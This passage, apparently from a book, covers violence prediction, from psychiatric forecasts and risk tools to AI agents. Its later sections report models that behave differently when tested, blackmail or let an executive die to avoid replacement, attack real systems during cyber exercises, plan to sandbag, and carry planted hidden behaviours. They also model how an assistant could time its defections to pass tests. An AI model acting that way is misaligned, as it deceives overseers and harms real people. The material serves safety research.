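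Experts' predictions of violence are hard to check because the authorities usually lock up the people whom experts call dangerous. If a detained patient never attacks anyone, the prediction may have been wrong, or the detention may have prevented an attack. Steadman, in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, argues that this hides psychiatrists' mistakes. The public hears about a patient who kills after release, but nobody can identify a detained patient who would have been harmless.

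A court ruling in 1966 gave researchers a rare chance to test predictions of violence. New York had kept a prisoner called Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital after his sentence ended, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated his right to equal protection of the law. As a result, New York moved 967 patients from secure hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. They were supposedly among the most dangerous mental patients in the state, and had been detained for an average of 14 years. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four and a half years. Only 20 per cent assaulted anyone, even counting assaults that caused no injury, and 24 went back to a secure hospital.

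These results show that most of the patients didn't need a secure hospital in 1966, but the original predictions may still have been right. The patients were much older by then, and people generally become less violent with age. Many also remained under supervision. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that four years after the move, about half were in ordinary mental hospitals, 27 per cent were living in the community and 14 per cent had died.

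Steadman and Cocozza's next study tested psychiatrists more directly. It followed defendants in New York whom the courts had found unfit to stand trial, and whom two psychiatrists had judged either dangerous or not dangerous. Both groups went first to secure hospitals. Of the 96 "dangerous" defendants who got out, police arrested 13 (14 per cent) for a violent crime over three years. Of the 70 "not dangerous" defendants who got out, they arrested 11 (16 per cent). The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a slight ability to predict violence, but not the ability that courts were relying on.

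A team led by Harry Kozol in Massachusetts seemed to do better. Of 49 patients it considered dangerous, 34.7 per cent committed another violent offence after release, compared with 8 per cent of those it had recommended for release. Steadman objects that the comparison was unfair because some of the supposedly dangerous patients had been free for about a year longer than the others, and Kozol's team didn't report how long most of the patients had been free. The extra year could explain part of the gap, though we can't tell how much. Even if the whole gap was real, nearly two out of three predictions of violence were wrong.

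### Predictions that decided who would die

In Texas, a prediction of violence could lead to a death sentence. After convicting someone of capital murder, the jury had to decide whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit more violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. In 1978, a jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him then answered questions about a hypothetical man with his history. Both testified that such a man would probably be violent again, and one of them, James Grigson, said he was "100% sure".

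In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify about whether a defendant would be dangerous. Barefoot's lawyers had argued that psychiatrists couldn't predict violence reliably enough to do so, and the American Psychiatric Association submitted a brief that supported them. The majority wrote that excluding such testimony would be "somewhat like asking us to disinvent the wheel", since judges and parole boards predict behaviour every day when they decide on bail, sentences and release. They saw little sense in barring psychiatrists from making these predictions if ordinary jurors could make them. They expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions.

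Justice Blackmun (1983), dissenting in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, objected that psychiatrists' predictions of violence were wrong two times out of three. The figure matches a review by the psychologist John Monahan, which the majority also discussed. Monahan had concluded that, among institutionalized people with a mental illness and a history of violence, at most one in three predictions of violence came true over several years. The figure leaves out everyone the psychiatrists judged safe, so it doesn't show that they would have done better by predicting the opposite. If only one patient in ten is violent, picking out a group in which one in three is violent takes some skill, but it doesn't justify a psychiatrist's claim to be certain.

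The majority's arguments are about whether jurors may hear a prediction, and don't make it more accurate. The safeguard the justices relied on didn't work very well for Barefoot, because his lawyers called no expert at the trial to contradict the two psychiatrists. Texas executed him in 1984, so nobody can know whether the psychiatrists were right about him.

Other prisoners on death row in Texas lived long enough for the juries' predictions to be checked. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) studied 92 people whom juries had sentenced to death as continuing threats, but who later had their sentences reduced or overturned. It compared them with 107 people convicted of capital murder whose juries had not found them to be a continuing threat. The two groups had similar records. For example, 18 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second had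 earlier convictions for serious violence.

Most of the prisoners behaved very well, but two of the 92 killed again, one in prison and one after release. A prediction that each of them would kill again would have been wrong 98 per cent of the time. The juries were not necessarily wrong about all of the other 90, because they had predicted violence in general, and many of the prisoners had little opportunity to commit it.

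The group was still dangerous by ordinary standards. Two killings by 92 people over at most 15 years come to at least 1,400 per million people per year, more than a hundred times the rate in the imaginary test example. Two cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a member of a very dangerous group can still be very unlikely to kill.

### What a risk score adds

Since the late 1980s, most assessors of violence have used structured instruments instead of unaided opinion. Some, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, are purely actuarial. Others, such as the HCR-20, provide a checklist of risk factors but leave the final rating to the assessor's professional judgement. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries, and found no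 evidence that the actuarial tools were more accurate than the checklists. Meehl's case for statistical rules may therefore be stronger against unaided opinion than against judgement that follows a checklist.

The instruments for predicting violence rated 92 per cent of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but they gave the same rating to 64 per cent of those who didn't. In the typical sample, 41 per cent of the people rated moderate or high risk became violent, compared with 9 per cent of those rated low risk.

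In the typical sample, 32 per cent of people became violent, so a moderate or high rating raised the estimated risk only from 32 to 41 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.64, or about 1.4. If a test for murder were equally weak, a flag would raise a person's estimated risk in the imaginary population from 10 in a million to about 14 in a million.

A low rating is more informative, because it reduces the estimate from 32 to 9 per cent. The instruments are therefore better at finding people who are fairly safe to release than at finding people who will be violent. By these figures, though, only about a quarter of people would get a low rating, and one in eleven of them would still be violent.

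Later research has not found much improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The four tools with enough good data scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while the violence instruments in the 2012 review had a median of 0.72. The ten HCR-20 items about a person's past did at least as well alone as all twenty items together.

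A tool can rank people fairly well and still give the wrong probabilities, for instance by doubling everyone's risk. To rule this out, researchers have to check its calibration, for example whether about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent risk become violent. Only one of the 50 studies did so, and Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 as having a high risk of bias. A more recent review plan, *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, says that researchers have tested violence tools mostly on offenders and forensic patients, and have paid less attention to whether the tools work for other people.

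### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

Berk and colleagues tried to forecast whether people on probation or parole in Philadelphia would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. They included attempts because whether a gunshot victim dies depends partly on luck, such as how quickly an ambulance arrives. From more than 66,000 cases that the city's probation and parole department took on between January 2002 and June 2004, they used 30,000 to build the forecast and the rest to test it.

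The usual statistical methods worked poorly because the base rate was so low. When Berk and colleagues tried logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, it picked out only two of the 30,000 people and was wrong about one of them. So they used a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. A tree might first separate people under 23 from everyone else, then divide each group by sex or criminal record. Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of cases, and each split uses one of a few randomly selected facts, so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. The most useful facts were a person's age, their age when they first came before an adult court, and their number of gun convictions.

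The results for the test cases were as follows:

| | Charged within two years | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

Of the 2,340 people the forecast flagged, 6.3 per cent faced a charge, compared with 1.04 per cent of everyone in the test. Berk and colleagues call this an eightfold improvement, though by these figures it is about sixfold. There were about 15 false alarms for every correct one, and the forecast missed 198 of the 345 people who faced charges. These counts aren't exact, because fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seemed to lead to an arrest, and some of the people counted as false alarms may have killed without getting caught.

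A forecast that nobody would kill would have been right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the random forest, but it would have missed every killer. Berk and colleagues had asked officials how bad each kind of error was, and adjusted the method to reflect the officials' view that missing a killer was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

If we take that ratio literally, flagging nobody would still have been better. The forecast missed 198 killers and raised 2,193 false alarms, which together are as bad as 198 × 10 + 2,193 = 4,173 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 killers, which is as bad as 345 × 10 = 3,450 false alarms. Even if a flag always prevented the crime, the forecast would be worth using only if missing a killer were at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

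The officials might well have accepted that higher ratio, because a flag led to help and closer supervision, not prison. Philadelphia set up a special unit for flagged people, where each officer had fewer than 20 cases instead of the usual 150 to 200 and could offer therapy and job training. Using the same forecast to lock people up would be much harder to justify, because the city would have had to detain about 16 people for two years to prevent each charge, and most of the killers would still have been free.

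### The British homicide project

The British government has also looked into predicting who will kill. In 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents obtained through freedom of information requests. *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes a "Homicide Prediction Project" that began in January 2023 and involved the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The Manchester force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. According to Statewatch, the people included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, and the ministry expected information about mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to be especially useful predictors. The documents also refer to "future operationalisation", which suggests that officials planned to put the system to practical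 use.

The ministry describes the project differently. It told Statewatch that the aim was to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson disputed Statewatch's account and said that the project was only for research and used data only from people with convictions. The spokesperson said it would examine whether extra police data could improve existing risk assessments, and that the ministry was preparing a report. An April 2025 Guardian article in Statewatch's *Media coverage* says that the project had by then been renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

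The dispute about whose data the project uses matters for accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose a tool as accurate as the Philadelphia forecast covered 500,000 people known to the police, of whom 50 would kill (both figures are invented). It would flag about 21 of the 50 and more than 33,000 others, so about 1 in 1,600 of the people flagged would kill. If the ministry applied the tool only to convicted people, with the same base rate as in Philadelphia, about 1 in 16 of those flagged would kill.

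Statewatch also argues that such a tool would build in racial bias, and points to the ministry's finding that an earlier system predicted reoffending less accurately for Black offenders than for white ones. In Philadelphia, removing race from the forecast would have increased its error by only 2 per cent, and Berk and colleagues suggest that a city might accept this to make the system more legitimate. However, removing race doesn't remove facts correlated with it, such as where a person lives. A tool that learns from arrests and charges may partly predict whom the police will pursue.

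### From a group to one person

If the Philadelphia forecast flagged a 20-year-old man, his lawyer could object that the 6.3 per cent figure describes 2,340 other people and that this man either will kill or won't. Fazel and colleagues make a similar point about risk instruments. They accept that the tools can be used to sort people roughly into groups, "but not to safely determine criminal prognosis in an individual case" (quoted in the National Elf Service's *Review finds insufficient evidence base*).

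The reply is that all probability judgements about individuals draw on groups. A surgeon who gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of surviving an operation relies on what happened to earlier patients. A psychiatrist who claims to ignore statistics and judge only the patient still needs experience of other people to know what the patient's behaviour means. If we know only that the forecast flagged the 20-year-old, 6.3 per cent is a sensible estimate of his risk, and replacing it with 0 or 100 per cent would be a mistake.

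But we usually know more about him than that. He may be a new father with a steady job, and the rate among flagged men like him could be much lower. Narrowing the group makes it resemble him more closely but leaves fewer people to learn from. If researchers found 20 such men and none had killed, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The forecast also can't account for a quarrel he will have next year, and small details of a situation can greatly change what people do.

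One also can't tell from a rate of 6.3 per cent how the risk is spread. Every flagged person might have the same small chance of killing, or a few might be almost certain to kill while the rest never would. A department deciding how many probation officers to hire can ignore the difference, since it should expect the same number of killings either way. The difference matters more to someone the state wants to detain. Detaining the whole group would punish 2,193 people because they resembled 147 others, and many people would think this unjust even if every probability was correct.

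### Robots and other agents

Base rates affect predictions in the same way for any agent, but an engineer has little data from which to estimate one for a new kind of robot. Berk and colleagues built their forecast from the records of 30,000 people, which included 322 charges. Without comparable records, the engineer may know that a test result makes danger six times as likely, but not whether it raises the probability from 1 per cent to 6 per cent or from 1 in a million to 6 in a million.

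Forecasts about people also rely on people being alike. Among probationers in Philadelphia, the risk of a homicide charge fell steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levelled off. A forecaster can apply this pattern to the next group of probationers without knowing what causes it, but there is no reason to expect a robot to become safer with age. A person's long history is informative because character usually changes slowly, whereas a software update can suddenly make years of a robot's history irrelevant.

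People also make their own decisions, so a large group's rate of violence is fairly stable from year to year. But copies of one robot share the same faults, so a forged doctor's order sent to every home on the same day might lead every copy to give a fatal dose.

An engineer can check a prediction that a rejected robot would have done harm by running a copy of it in simulation, provided that the copy behaves as the robot would in a real home. A court cannot check a prediction about a prisoner this way, because it has no copy of him to release.

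## Agents that behave differently when they think they are being tested

Simulations and the calculations about clean test records both depend on the robot behaving the same way in tests as it does outside them. Some agents behave differently in tests, and an agent doesn't need a mind to do this.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use this case in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to explain that their worries about AI don't depend on consciousness, desires or true understanding. The software only had to act as if it were reasoning about the test.

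People planned the Volkswagen deception, but deception can also arise without a plan. Kovařík and colleagues describe researchers who were evolving small self-copying programs. To avoid fast copiers, the researchers checked each program's copying rate during certain test periods. The programs evolved to copy slowly in those periods and fast the rest of the time. Similarly, some weeds have evolved to look like crops because farmers pull up the weeds they recognise. Anyone who tests many versions of an agent and keeps those that pass is selecting for passing the test, which an agent can do without behaving well at other times.

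Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is being tested. It spoils a test only if it changes what the agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore defines a separate property, evaluation invariance, which is how similarly an agent behaves whether or not it thinks it is being tested. For example, a driver who always keeps to the speed limit is invariant even if she notices every police car.

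### A game between a tester and an agent

Kovařík and colleagues work out what a company can learn from testing an AI coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees nothing wrong, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Each time, the assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a security flaw. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, meaning that it would prefer to defect once in use. An aligned assistant always complies.

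Suppose first that a misaligned assistant defects in 1 per cent of cases, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A pass cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 to 20,000. A misaligned assistant that did pass would write about 100 flawed programs.

Now suppose that the assistant recognises every test and cares only about what happens in use. It complies 1,000 times and passes, then defects as often as it likes once in use. An aligned assistant passes too, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. The tests still show some of what the assistant can do, which helps if the company is worried about incompetence.

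The most interesting case is an assistant that can't tell tests from use and doesn't remember earlier cases. It has to defect at the same rate *p* in both. If each defection in use is worth 1 to it, and everything else is worth 0, its expected payoff is its chance of passing times the number of defections that follow:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*.

| Rate of defection | Chance of passing | Flawed programs if it passes | Expected payoff |
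|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The assistant's payoff is highest at a rate of 1 in 1,001. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, writes about 10 flawed programs. A pass is much weaker evidence than it was for an assistant with a fixed rate, because it reduces the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent. But the tests also reduce the harm, since without them the assistant would have written 10,000 flawed programs. Running 10,000 tests would reduce the harm further without making the company more likely to catch the assistant. The assistant's best rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000, which would still give it a 37 per cent chance of passing, and it would then write about one flawed program.

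The answer changes if the assistant benefits from honest work. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, its best plan is never to defect if a harmless use is worth at least 1/1,001 as much to it as a defection, because it would lose 10,000 harmless uses if caught. An assistant that dislikes honest work as much as it likes defecting would defect in about half of all cases, and would almost certainly fail within the first few tests.

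### Occasional clues

Most real tests are neither obvious nor perfectly disguised. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes sees proof that it is in a test, or that it is in use. Its best strategy is to comply when it sees proof of a test and defect when it sees proof of use. Its best choice the rest of the time depends on which kind of proof is more common.

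As an invented example, suppose that the assistant can never recognize a test as a test, but can recognize one real use in 100 as real. It can comply whenever it sees no proof that the use is real, pass every test, and later write roughly 100 flawed programs. This works however many tests the company runs. With 1,000 tests, waiting for proof is the assistant's best plan if it can recognize at least one real use in 1,001, and adding tests makes waiting more attractive.

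If the assistant can recognise half the tests for certain, but can never be certain that a use is real, only 500 of the company's tests are effective. The assistant's best plan is to defect in about one in 500 of the cases it can't identify. It again has a 37 per cent chance of passing, but if it passes, about 20 flawed programs follow instead of 10. More tests help in this case, because the assistant won't recognise half of them.

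An engineer who tests the home-care robot may therefore gain more by making the simulated home realistic than by running it for longer.

Kovařík and colleagues stress that these models are simple. The models assume, for example, that the tester recognises every defection. If some harm looks like an honest mistake, a misaligned assistant can do that kind of harm both in tests and in use, and the tester will not catch it however many tests they run. The models also assume that the agent pursues one goal consistently and plans perfectly. We need evidence to know how closely any actual AI system fits that description.

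### How often AI models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before their developers release them. In 96 per cent of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

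A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently. Anthropic has tried to count the cases where suspicion makes a difference, using tools that read a model's internal states. cheema reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. Without knowing whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, a reader can't tell whether to raise or lower an estimate of the danger.

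The problem has already led some assessors to abandon a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### A test in which a model could let someone die

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested something close to the engineer's question about murder. It gave 16 models from several developers full access to the email systems of invented companies. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. The model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring rescuers, and most of the models did so in at least some runs.

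Cancelling an alert is an action, so these results are easier to interpret than a robot's failure to help a choking patient. It is harder to tell whether the models believed the executive was real. Anthropic acknowledged that this scenario was less realistic than the others in the study. A model that took it for fiction might have been continuing a thriller, and writing a murder into a story doesn't show that the writer would commit one.

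In another scenario from the same study, Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed someone in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. If suspicion had the same effect in the lethal scenario, it would have made the models look safer than they were.

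Nobody assigned the beliefs in that comparison at random, so something else about a particular run might have made the model both more likely to blackmail and less likely to mention a test. Researchers have to change the belief to find out whether it affects the model's behavior.

### Changing what a model believes about a test

Anthropic weakened signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes. This suggests that it had been behaving better because it suspected it was being tested, although altering a model's internal signals may have other effects too.

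A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other trap tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. An assessor who relied on the traps would have thought it far more honest than it was. The results come from a couple of days' work by one person, who calls them very tentative.

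*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

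This may explain why peralice's line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line said that there was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. A model that thinks the tester is checking its honesty has a reason to be honest. If it thinks the tester only wants to see whether it can finish the task, it may ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real use. An engineer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every agent behaves a little worse in real use than in tests.

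### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

An agent can also think it is in a test when it isn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a target machine in a made-up scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because the exercises were misconfigured.

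In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. At one point it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package there would be wrong, but one step later it concluded that the site was fake.

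Anthropic at first accepted these statements and reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about beliefs based only on the model's statements. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence was real.

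The researchers then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the malicious package, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs whether or not the signs were strengthened. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of runs.

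A second model, which Anthropic uses internally, was more responsive. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica, and attacked its neighbours on the network. When it recognised the name of a real company, it stopped. Anthropic reran the episode from that moment to see how often the model would back off within ten actions:

| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the model backed off |
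|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Replaced signs of a real company with fake ones | 0% |
| Started its reasoning with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Started its reasoning by saying that the situation was simulated | 0% |
| Started its reasoning by saying that the situation was real | 100% |

Given the same task, the same model either always stopped or never did, depending on one sentence about where it was. The 5.5 per cent also shows that the model stopped when it did partly by luck.

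Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So an agent that knows its situation is real can still do harm if it is wrong about what it is allowed to do.

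AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, during a test in which Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers weren't sure at first to what extent the model had thought the scenario was fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking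 would harm real people.

### What an agent would do depends on what it believes

A person who shoots a colleague with a prop gun on a film set hasn't shown any willingness to kill. If the gun turns out to be loaded, the colleague dies all the same. To predict what an agent will do in a situation, an assessor therefore has to know what the agent will take the situation to be. If *m* is the probability that the agent mistakes real use for a test, then

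probability of harm in use = *m* × (probability of harm when it believes it is in a test) + (1 − *m*) × (probability of harm when it believes the situation is real).

Suppose the engineer tests two robots, one careless and one concealing. The careless robot gives a fatal dose in one request out of 10 when it thinks the patient is simulated, and never when it thinks the patient is real. It mistakes a real home for a simulation once in 10,000 requests, so in use it gives a fatal dose once in 100,000 requests. The concealing robot never gives a fatal dose when it thinks it is being tested, but gives one in one request out of 100 when it thinks the patient is real, and it never confuses the two. If both robots recognize all 3,000 tests as tests, the careless one gives about 300 fatal doses to simulated patients and the concealing one gives none. The engineer would reject the careless robot and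 release the concealing one, which is a thousand times more dangerous in use.

The careless robot is still far too dangerous to release, and the danger may be greater still. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. A robot trained mostly in simulated homes could have the same bias, which might make *m* much higher than the engineer expects.

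The formula also treats a belief as something an agent either has or lacks. Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't fit this very well, because its answers about whether the situation was real shifted with the wording of the question, and making it say that the target might be real didn't stop it. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning. A film actor who doesn't check whether a gun is loaded because he wants to finish the scene is reckless, even if he sincerely believes it's unloaded. Järviniemi and colleagues accordingly advise assessors to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

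This seems right for an agent that uses the belief that it is in a simulation as an excuse, but it is less clear for one that has good reason to believe it. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and in every one of those it had first said, correctly, that the surroundings or the people were fake. Newer models did severe harm in about a third of runs, again only after saying that the environment was simulated. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this behaviour would carry over to real systems. Milgram's critics raise the same doubt about his experiments, because participants may not have believed that the shocks were real.

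### Innocent reasons for behaving better in a test

An agent can behave better when observed without having bad intentions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at spotting tests, and that Anthropic's researchers concluded the effect on its behaviour wasn't malicious. They compared it to people who are on their best behaviour when they think someone cares.

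Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which noticing a test led to a better choice. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it started planning to get some answers wrong. It then reflected that this looked like a test of its ethics and gave the correct answers. The transcript could show either a model that remembered its principles when prompted or one that was willing to cheat until it suspected a trap.

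A model may also be trying to give testers what they want, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, and may guess wrongly what that is. Or it may have learned a habit in training that happens to depend on cues found in tests, without any intention, as with the Volkswagen software.

Careless and deliberate harm need different remedies. A developer could train a careless robot to act as though its patients might always be real, but that would do little about a robot that is waiting for the right moment to kill. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the models did not try to hide what they had done and pursued no goal beyond the exercise, which is evidence against the idea that they had been waiting for a chance to do harm.

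If an agent has an innocent reason for behaving differently when it thinks it is being tested, the test is no more accurate. Most drivers who slow down beside a police car mean no harm, but their speed there is still a poor guide to how fast they drive on an empty road.

### How well tests before release have predicted behaviour in use

Anthropic audited its models before releasing them, but the audits didn't reveal misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. It hadn't tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The models don't seem to have needed to conceal anything for the audits to miss the problem, since nobody had tested them in the relevant situation. Hsu and Arnesen's tests, on the other hand, made six models look worse than they were in comparable real use. Together, these results don't support any simple correction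 for estimating real behaviour from test scores.

One remedy is to build tests from failures that have already happened. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that works on long tasks, and says that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. Another remedy is to reuse real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details, and replays their openings to an unreleased model. The model then receives the kinds of request that users make, with fewer signs of an artificial test. OpenAI says that evidence from real usage is less vulnerable to test awareness, but that outside assessors can rarely get it because the conversations are private.

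A test for a first killing can't be built from an earlier incident, and a year of ordinary conversations may not include the one that would trigger the killing. Replaying a conversation is also easier than replaying events in a home, where the test has to simulate convincingly how the patient, the visitors and the drug drawer would respond to whatever the robot does next.

UK AISI has tried to make test environments more convincing, with a tool that it says simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Kovařík and colleagues think it is an open question whether testers will keep up. More capable AI should help them build realistic tests, but it will also be better at telling those tests from reality.

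Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of the test. Anthropic has some evidence that training matters. It gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But those scores also came from simulated tests, so the extra exercises may have partly taught the model what such tests look like.

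## Inspection, proof and restricted design as grounds for trust

A robot that recognises every test can choose what the engineer sees it do, but it may have less control over what the engineer finds inside it. If inspection fails too, the engineer can try to prove that part of the system is safe, or build the robot so that it can't do certain kinds of harm even if it wants to.

### Looking inside a network

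Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that picks out one fact from those numbers, such as whether a model is about to write insecure code. Researchers fit the formula to activations from cases where they already know whether that fact is true. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions probes that detected when "sleeper agents" were about to misbehave. Researchers had trained these models to behave well until a certain trigger appeared.

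An auditor has a harder job because they aren't told what to look for. In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four groups of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

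Human auditors cannot be reused once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. Half of the models learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. All were then trained not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

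| What the auditor had besides an ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model wrote the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the auditor's tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Records of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| A version of the model with its internal signals pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

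None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but they made the auditor slightly worse on models with the tougher training against confession.

One reason is that evidence is easier to produce than to interpret. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The version pushed towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have.

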